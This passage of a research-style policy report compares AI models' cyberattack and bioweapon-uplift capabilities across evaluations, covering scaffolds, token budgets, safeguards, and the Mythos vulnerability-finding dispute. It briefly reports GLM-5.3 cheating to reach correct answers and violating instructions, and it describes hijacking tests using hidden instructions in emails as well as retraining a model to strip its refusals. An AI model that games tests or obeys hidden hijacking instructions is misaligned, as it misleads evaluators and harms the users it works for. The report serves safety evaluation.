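The simulated network leaves more room for doubt. A model that stalls at step 11 with tokens to spare probably won't get further with a larger budget, but it might with a different scaffold. A scaffold that kept better notes or split up the work could help if GLM-5.2 stalled because it lost track of a long plan, but would do little if the model lacked the hacking skill that the next step required.

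A November test by the Israeli company A Security suggests how much a scaffold might matter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company put seven models into the same system of four cooperating agents and gave each model the same 100 leads to work through in purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the planted flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. None of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did better.

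In this test, the scaffold divided up the job and the models started from leads, which may have helped the models that are weakest at long plans. But A Security used newer models than AISI did, and different tasks, so nobody can tell from these two tests how much of the difference came from the scaffold. Public safeguards might also have held back the closed models. A fair experiment would run the same models on the same network with both kinds of scaffold.

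### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, so they had to test the model as a hosted service. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how it was hosted, and called the results preliminary.

The table gives their results. The decimals for ExploitBench come from The Decoder, which published the values in the assessment's chart.

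| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. In earlier tests, the two most capable closed models completed the network in six and seven runs out of ten. If Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, its other nine runs stopped at about step 15 on average. TechInformed points out that later steps take more work because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 of 32 has therefore done less than half the work.

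A single success in ten runs is weak evidence about reliability, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But it shows that the model can complete the attack, and an attacker who can try again may not need reliability. If the true rate is 10 percent and the runs are independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

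UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access. This falls short of OpenAI's High threshold, whose definition includes reasonably well-defended targets. The Last Ones, a test network, has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts, and a deliberately planted attack route.

It is hard to say whether the institutes' testing methods made Kimi K3's results too low. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals are an unlikely cause. The token limit is a possible cause, because a model that writes at length reaches it sooner. The institutes report the average step reached within 100 million tokens, but not how many of the nine failed runs ended because the model ran out of tokens.

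Moonshot has since released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests and try other settings. AISI had said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were public. The joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, still contains only the preliminary tests of the hosted model.

### One model, two ExploitBench scores

GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, but 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9, in CAISI's own report, which NIST released six days earlier, on 17 July. If the later score has a similar standard error, the 2.6-point difference is about twice its standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce.

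CAISI does not explain the difference in either document. In its report, it says it ran its own version of the benchmark, with a scaffold that closely matched the official one and a limit of 300 messages per task. The joint assessment doesn't include these details, so the institutes may have changed the scaffold, the limit or the way they counted successes. The average for the leading American models in the joint assessment was also much higher than Mythos Preview's 57.2 percent, the best score in CAISI's report. The institutes did not name the models in that average, so newer models could account for the rise, but GLM-5.2 was the same model in both documents.

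A three-point difference matters because Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by only eight. Taking Kimi K3's 32 percent from one document and GLM-5.2's 21.4 percent from the other would put the lead at nearly eleven points. Scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the testers also used the same set-up.

### What CAISI switched on and off

CAISI described its set-up for testing GLM-5.2 in unusual detail. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented servers. It chose a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. Compression saves memory but can make a model less accurate. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including how much text the model could handle and how much it reasoned before answering.

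To check that compression or a configuration error hadn't weakened the model, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, and reproduced Z.ai's results. This check takes little effort and is useful, since a badly installed model would probably fail it. But both tests consist of short questions, so they could miss a fault that appears only after hours of work with tools, and the Chinese models are furthest behind on long tasks. CAISI would have learned more about that risk by reproducing Z.ai's score on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

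Z.ai's formatting prompt could also have decided a ranking. Mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on two of the three mathematics tests. If GLM-5.2 alone had lost five points without it, Opus 4.8 would have led on all three. CAISI doesn't say whether the prompt helped every model equally. If it did, the ranking would be the same without it.

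CAISI distinguished between model-level safeguards, which are refusals the developer has trained into the model, and system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, which screen the model's inputs and outputs.

| Tests | American closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | System-level safeguards off, trained refusals on | Trained refusals on |
| Safeguards and resistance to hijacking | Both layers on, as for the public | Trained refusals on, with nothing added, as for someone running the model at home |

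The American models in the capability tests were special versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI did not remove trained refusals from any model. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's cybersecurity results, since the model never refused in the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to look for refusals. It could matter more in biology, where GLM-5.2 declined some sensitive questions.

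Tests of safeguards are the ones that show what the public can do with the models. In these tests, a closed model can score far below an open-weight model of equal ability because the closed model's classifiers block the work.

### What a token budget buys

Equal token budgets may not mean equal effort, because testers count tokens differently. An agent usually re-reads the whole history each time it acts, so most of the tokens it processes are old text. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens per turn and gets back 1,000 tokens of results. After n turns, it has read about 1,000n² tokens. It reaches 100 million after about 316 turns, and less than 1 percent of them are new text.

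AISI appears to count all of this text, since a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, or 85 cents per million tokens, far less than Anthropic charges for newly written text. CAISI instead weights the tokens, counting output in full, new input at 23 percent, and total input, including everything re-read, at 2 percent. It used a limit of 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and its hacking challenges. In the example, 316 turns come to about 2.4 million weighted tokens, so that limit would end the run after about 195 turns. A budget of "1 million tokens" in one report can therefore allow more than half as many turns as a budget of "100 million" in another.

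A token limit also gives a wordy model fewer turns. If the agent wrote 3,000 tokens per turn instead of 1,000, it would reach AISI's limit after about 224 turns instead of 316. A limit on messages, such as the 300 in CAISI's ExploitBench runs, instead favors a wordy model, because it doesn't restrict the length of each message.

The right token limit also rises as models improve. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network, Zero Energy, in every run that finished. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 70 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. AISI added that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results, so its tests may underestimate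 closed models too.

Measuring effort in money instead of tokens changes the comparison a great deal. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would buy almost two runs with GLM-5.2 or about 71 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

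Cheap repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of independent runs needs nine runs to match a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time in one. If each run costs less than a ninth as much, the weaker model would cost an attacker less overall. Repetition helps only if success varies by chance, not if every run stalls at the same step. On a real network, dozens of failed attacks would also probably alert someone.

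Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, found a similar difference in price between models that were closer in ability. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Wired, gives the results of Vals's simulated attacks on company networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, met about 81 percent of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's model met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so one attempt with OpenAI's model cost as much as about 6 to 23 with DeepSeek's.

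### Three rules for a fair comparison

Testers can try to be fair in at least three ways, and two models that look equal under one may look far apart under another.

| Rule | What the testers hold equal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budget | Tokens, messages or money, usually in one scaffold | One scaffold may suit one model better |
| Equal optimisation effort | The work that goes into tuning each model's set-up | Effort is hard to measure |
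| Each model at its best | Nothing, except that testers stop when more work no longer helps | Testers rarely know they have reached the best |

AISI's study and most of CAISI's tests follow the equal-budget rule. It is the easiest to describe and repeat, and it leaves testers little freedom to favour a model. But a common scaffold favours models trained with something similar, and CAISI used a simple general-purpose one for most of its tasks with tools. Testers can check whether the budget is holding a model back by plotting its progress against tokens, as AISI did for The Last Ones. If the curve is flat by the limit, the budget isn't the constraint.

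To equalize effort, testers could give each model the same number of hours of tuning, or the same number of trial prompts and scaffolds. Hours are a poor measure because an engineer who knows a model gets more done in an hour, and trials are easier to count. CAISI already does something like this when it tests resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document. For each model, it picks the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measures that attack's success rate on another set. It also runs an automated search for new attacks against each model and compares the models after the same number of candidate attacks.

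A tester could measure capability the same way, by trying 30 scaffolds with each model on practice tasks and then scoring the model on fresh tasks with the scaffold that did best. If the tester chose the scaffold using the scored tasks, luck would inflate the score.

Testing each model at its best comes closest to what a capability threshold describes, because thresholds concern what someone could do with a model. It is also the most open-ended approach. A determined user of an open-weight model can, among other things, weaken its refusals and train it further. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the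 measures. Nobody has independently verified the figures. If they are right, a test of the released model would produce the lower score, but a user with the right data might recover some of the difference by continuing the training.

More effort can also produce successes that don't count. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular's evaluations of GLM-5.3 found successful multistage attacks and, in a separate test, violations of the instructions. A tester who keeps trying until a model succeeds has to check how it succeeded, especially if one success in many attempts decides the result.

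Under a competitor clause, testing one's own model too lightly is more dangerous than testing the rival's too lightly. A developer that under-tests its own model could conclude that the model is no more capable than the rival's and loosen its safeguards, when the model is actually well ahead. Under-testing the rival's model makes the developer's lead look larger, which is a reason to keep the safeguards. A developer that relies on parity should therefore try to bring out its own model's full capabilities. Equal testing budgets aren't enough for this if the developer's model gains more from tuning.

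The opposite mistake, underestimating a model, is worse for people who defend computer networks. They want to know how soon attackers will have a given ability without safeguards, and light testing of open-weight models gives them false comfort. AISI wrote its study largely for these defenders, so its underestimate of open-weight models, even if slight, could hurt its readers.

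## Did small open models really match Claude Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities?

Testers can also make two models look equal by giving one of them an easier task. This was the central issue in a public dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By 9 April, AISLE, a Prague security company, had reported that small models, several of them free to download, produced much of the same analysis. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no competitor clause applied, but the same reasoning could be applied to AISLE's report.

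The dispute mixed up three tasks: recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out, finding a flaw unaided in a large body of code, and building a working attack on it (an exploit). AISLE's initial evidence concerned the first task, which is the easiest, while OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires the other two.

### Recognising a flaw in supplied code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and test its guesses. The researchers ran many copies in parallel, each focused on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A final copy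 then checked the reports.

About a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and built a working attack that exploits it.

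AISLE gave the models the flawed code instead of having them search for it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes isolating the function (a self-contained block of code) that contained each flaw. He added some context, such as which data came from the network, and asked the models to look for vulnerabilities. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also hinted at the kind of arithmetic to check. Each model answered in a single reply, without using tools or running code.

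All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. Only GPT-OSS-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, produced a full explanation of the OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 produced a partial one, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust. The "eight out of eight" result therefore applies only to the simpler FreeBSD flaw, which Fort himself called straightforward.

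A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested this and published the results on 9 April. The models caught the flaw in the original code every time, but they raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b was right about the repaired code in all three runs, and Qwen3 32B in two of three. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called both versions vulnerable every time, so their verdicts could not show whether the flaw was there.

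False alarms matter more as the amount of code grows. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model catches all ten but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would report about 510 functions, and only one in 51 would be flawed. Repaired code is harder to judge than ordinary safe code, so the false-alarm rate across a whole program would probably be lower than Fort's, but even at a much lower rate, false alarms would outnumber the real flaws.

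Fort called his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and said they did not demonstrate that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw from start to finish. He also wrote that Mythos Preview was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree". He claimed that cheap models can do much of the analysis once a good system has narrowed the search.

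Others who repeated the claim tended to leave out that AISLE had supplied the code snippets. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published anecdotes with smaller, cheaper models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* mentioned the snippets, but its headline described small open models as hunting the same bugs.

### Making the models search

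Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, tested what happens when models have to do more of the searching. Its *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models that Semgrep counts as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model had eight runs on each flaw with the whole file and eight with only the function that contained the flaw. The prompt just asked the model to find the vulnerability.

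The table shows the number of runs, out of eight, in which the model's main finding was the right flaw, even if the model explained it only partly.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 or 4 |
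| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Given the whole file, the models succeeded in three of 80 runs. Given only the function, most got at least part of the answer, but few explained the OpenBSD flaw fully. They named all three of its components in only four of 40 runs, and in one of those DeepSeek R1 then called the code safe. DeepSeek's last entry is uncertain because Semgrep reports no successes in its text but four in its run-by-run table.

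Semgrep also described a third condition, in which models get a precise description of how the flaw works, and said they then find it reliably. It reported no runs of its own and cited AISLE's prompts instead. Those prompts are weak support because, by Fort's account, they gave the models hints, not a full explanation, and seven of the eight models still failed to explain the OpenBSD flaw completely. Nobody has published a test of the same models with and without the hints, so it is unclear how much the hints helped.

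Semgrep's headline result, that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", is also more negative than its table. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run when given only the function and no description. On that flaw, Semgrep's tests partly support AISLE.

The tests also can't show how far the other models trail Mythos Preview, because Semgrep did not test it, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how often it finds either flaw when it looks at the right file. A model that fails all eight runs could still succeed in as many as 31 percent of runs, and someone who can afford hundreds of runs could find the flaw with a much lower success rate. Both flaws were included because Mythos Preview had found them, so the tests leave out any flaws that it missed and other models might have caught.

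### What later replications added

An academic test in May isolated the effect of the task more clearly because it included a model from Fort's study. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, with three attempts at each flaw. In Fort's study, Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run when it saw only the relevant function. When it had to find the flaw in the files, it missed it all three times. Over all 18 attempts, it proposed 21 flaws, more than either of the other models, and none was the right one.

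GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of its 18 attempts and a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 in one. David and Gervais list the second model under the identifier for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so its score is probably not evidence of how Opus 4.7 performs.

Better software around a model can do some of the narrowing that Fort did by hand. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes having a model divide a file into chunks and assign each chunk to a separate copy of itself. With this method, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, though it had failed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in a cryptography library every time, but only got close to two others. Vidoc sells security software and graded the results itself. The models it tested were also closed and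 near the frontier, so the results don't show that small open models can do the same.

### AISLE's evidence from real software

*System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that Fort built to test whether cheap models could find flaws without someone choosing the code for them. One call to a model summarises each file, a second looks for flaws, and several further rounds try to weed out false alarms. Fort ran it on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the scanner's checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed at least one, and the security team was investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old.

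This is much better evidence of unaided search than the first study, and the weekend's model calls cost less than $100 in total. But GPT-5.4 nano is a closed model, and Fort tried open-weight models only on files he knew contained flaws. GPT-OSS-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, GPT-OSS-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. The scanner also reduced false alarms. GPT-OSS-20b, which had flagged the repaired FreeBSD code every time in the first study, did not flag it in any of three runs with the scanner.

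In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent blogger clearbluejar reports running the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, the subsystem that contained the famous flaw. Neither model reported the flaw on the first pass, though GPT-OSS-20b spotted it before discarding it during the checks. On repeat scans of the right file, Google's Gemma 4 31B caught it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14.

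False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's first pass ended with 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect, and it wasn't the one the blogger was looking for. He then had the same model check whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, which cut the list to five. When he ran this check on the real FreeBSD flaw, the model kept it all five times. He sells a course on such methods, but he also published his code and results.

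AISLE's strongest evidence comes from its full commercial system, which is far more elaborate than the scanner. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts publicly credited vulnerabilities. In FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic were credited with three each over the same release cycle. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE was credited with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days before Anthropic did.

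The best-documented comparison is curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. In May, a scan with Mythos Preview found one real vulnerability in curl, of low severity. AISLE's system and two other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in that code over the previous eight to ten months, according to curl's maintainer, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. But AISLE kept finding flaws after the Mythos scan, and says it found six of the 18 vulnerabilities that curl disclosed in a later release. In August, Fort, in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reported six more within days of Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security finding none.

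These results are good evidence that AISLE's system can find flaws that Mythos Preview misses. They aren't evidence that the two are equally good at finding flaws in general, because the number of vulnerabilities credited to each side depends on how long it searched and how much it spent. AISLE has worked on curl for about a year. Anthropic's public total was also incomplete, because it doesn't disclose the details of a flaw until developers fix it, and they had fixed fewer than 1 percent of its findings when it announced the model. The results also don't support the claim about small open models. AISLE says that it uses widely available models and ones derived from open-source models, but it doesn't say which model found which flaw.

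### What each side stood to gain

AISLE sells the kind of system it was arguing is important. According to The Next Web, it has marketed one product as about ten times more cost-efficient than models such as Mythos. In October, Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, agreed to buy AISLE and make Fort its vice-president of AI security. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* reports that AISLE had drawn attention that week by claiming credit for 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's latest release.

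Anthropic gains customers and influence if people think only its model has a dangerous ability. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers, which would make the safety explanation incomplete. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, and it concluded that language models work best when conventional software first picks out suspicious code.

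These interests don't settle who is right, but outsiders can check some of the evidence. AISLE published its prompts and scanner, and Semgrep published its test materials. Outsiders can't check the Mythos Preview results without access to the model.

### From finding a flaw to attacking with it

AISLE said explicitly after Fort's tests that it wasn't claiming to match Mythos Preview at autonomous exploit generation. Fort told his models which protections were missing and asked how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible outlines. When he described the main practical obstacle, none proposed the solution that Mythos Preview had used. Several suggested alternatives, but he didn't test them.

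Carlini and colleagues' results show that a model can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic reported these figures about its own models. Even Mythos Preview sometimes found a flaw that it couldn't exploit, as in one virtual-machine program.

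So a developer that fully accepted AISLE's claim would still lack evidence that small open models had reached OpenAI's Critical level. Defenders can reasonably care less about whether a model can write exploits, because they don't need an exploit to fix a flaw. The later tests of GLM-5.3 gave better evidence about exploits because the model had to write them.

### Whether the rival is a model or a system

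Fort argues more broadly that the system around a model matters more than the model. If he is right, a developer that tests rivals' models without the systems around them could fail to notice that a rival has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do with tools, and an attacker doesn't care whether an ability comes from the model's weights or from the software that directs it. A set of cheap models that could find flaws in hardened software and build working attacks without expert help would be as dangerous as a single model that could.

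Whether such a system counts depends on who can get it and how much expert work it still requires. Anyone can download Fort's simple scanner, but AISLE controls access to its full system, much as the developer of a closed model does. Fort's team reviewed 30 to 40 candidates from the FreeBSD scan, which is manageable for a security company but hard for a novice. OpenAI's Critical level also rules out human intervention, so a system that depends on expert reviewers would not meet it.

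Before claiming parity with such a system, a developer should test its own model in the best system available, including the rival's if it can get access. If the developer's model then finds many more flaws than the cheap models, or builds exploits they can't, releasing it would add risk even though the rival's system is impressive.

OpenAI's competitor clause covers a "system" that another frontier developer has built or released, so it doesn't fit AISLE well, because AISLE assembled its system largely from models that others had trained. Cohere, which trains its own models, completed its purchase of AISLE in November, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*. If OpenAI counts Cohere as a frontier developer, the same system might fall outside the clause in October and inside it in November, without any change in what an attacker could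 do with it.

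## Why are claims about biological weapons capability harder to check?

A tester can check an exploit by running it. If the attack works, the target program crashes, leaks data or runs the attacker's code, and a script can record the result. Cyber tests leave out defenders and much else that a real attacker would face, but nobody has to judge whether a given step succeeded.

Biological thresholds can't be tested directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask whether a model would enable people with basic training to make a weapon they otherwise couldn't. The model only gives advice. A person has to understand it, notice when it is wrong and carry it out in a laboratory, often over weeks. Testers can't let volunteers try to make a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about biology or laboratory work with harmless materials. Anyone claiming that a rival's model matches another in biology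 is therefore comparing the two on a substitute, and also has to show that results on the substitute reflect the real danger.

### What question sets measure

Most published comparisons use question sets. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses several from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk. In three of them, each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and no false ones.

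The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge. Beam scored 48.5 percent, eighth among 13 open-weight models. According to SecureBio, a score of 33 percent beats the median expert, and all 13 models scored above 43 percent. So the test can't show which of them, if any, is close to a weapons threshold.

The test also can't rank the models very well. Five models scored three to four points higher than Beam, but with 200 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about five points if the results are independent. Reflection AI says the scores don't show whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's experiments.

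Biology tests also differ from cyber tests in how they are marked. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test asks for written answers, and Reflection AI used a jury of three AI models to mark them: Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. All three were also in the comparison, so each helped to mark its own answers. An outsider would have to reread the answers to find out whether the jury was fair.

### Novices in a laboratory

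The best evidence about what novices can do with a model comes from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and received no instructions.

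Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers, and 76 people to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

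But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help could have cut success by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

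Other results lean towards a modest benefit:

- The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent without AI, which just missed significance. They also got there about six days sooner.
- The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 percent.

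Hong and colleagues planned the pooled analysis only after the trial, because the main measure had been so uninformative. The pooled result therefore deserves less weight than one from an analysis they had committed to in advance.

The models often recommended wrong materials for the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches a beginner more than reading about it.

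### The same generation of models at a computer

A second trial used many of the same models and found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems that they could solve entirely at a computer. Ten people without a science background alternated between answering questions with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without AI.

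| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Success without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | about 5% accuracy |
| Success with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | over 17% accuracy |
| Estimated effect of AI | Success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) | Odds of a right answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |

The AI group was about 3.5 times as accurate, which is the fairer number to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the group as 4.16 times more accurate, and the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats this, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Even at 3.5, the gap between the trials is large. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

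The computer trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had access to AI, and a few found some of the public test questions online. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

Its most useful result for parity claims concerns the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which Reflection AI also used. The best model working alone scored 49.2 percent. Novices who could consult several models scored 25.3 percent, a loss of about half the best model's score, and did worse than experts without AI, who scored 32.5 percent. The loss varies, since novices with AI beat the experts on a virology test, 27.7 percent to 22.2. Developers usually publish only the score of the model alone.

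### What the trials mean for a claim that a model had crossed

Claude Opus 4 was available in the laboratory trial from the start, and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. As a precaution, their developers were protecting both models as if they had crossed a biological threshold, but the trial did not establish that either had. So someone who said in 2025 that a rival's model had crossed the threshold because it matched Claude Opus 4 had no laboratory evidence for the claim, even if the two models were equally capable.

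The opposite claim, that no model of that generation had crossed the threshold, has only weak support. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those given AI access never uploaded an image to a model. More practised users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

OpenAI and Anthropic also haven't set a number for how much help is enough. If "significantly help" in their policies meant tripling a novice's chance of success on a typical task, the pooled estimate would be decent evidence that these models fell short. If it meant a 50 percent increase, the trial would be inconclusive. Two people who accept every figure in the trial could therefore still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

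The laboratory trial included no open-weight models, although a competitor clause has the most force for them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap held, open-weight models caught up with the trial's models around the start of 2026 and have since passed them. The same report says that the best models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. No published laboratory trial seems to cover models this strong.

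### OpenAI's test of its own open model

A developer can avoid the question of where a capability threshold lies by comparing its model with one it has already judged to be below that threshold. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked what a skilled attacker with millions of dollars for computing could do with the model after its release. They trained it further so that it stopped refusing and got better at biology. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

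The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually not by much:

| Comparison | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Within noise of all three open-weight models |
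| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Significantly ahead of the other open-weight models |
| SecureBio's four tests, average | About level with o3; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

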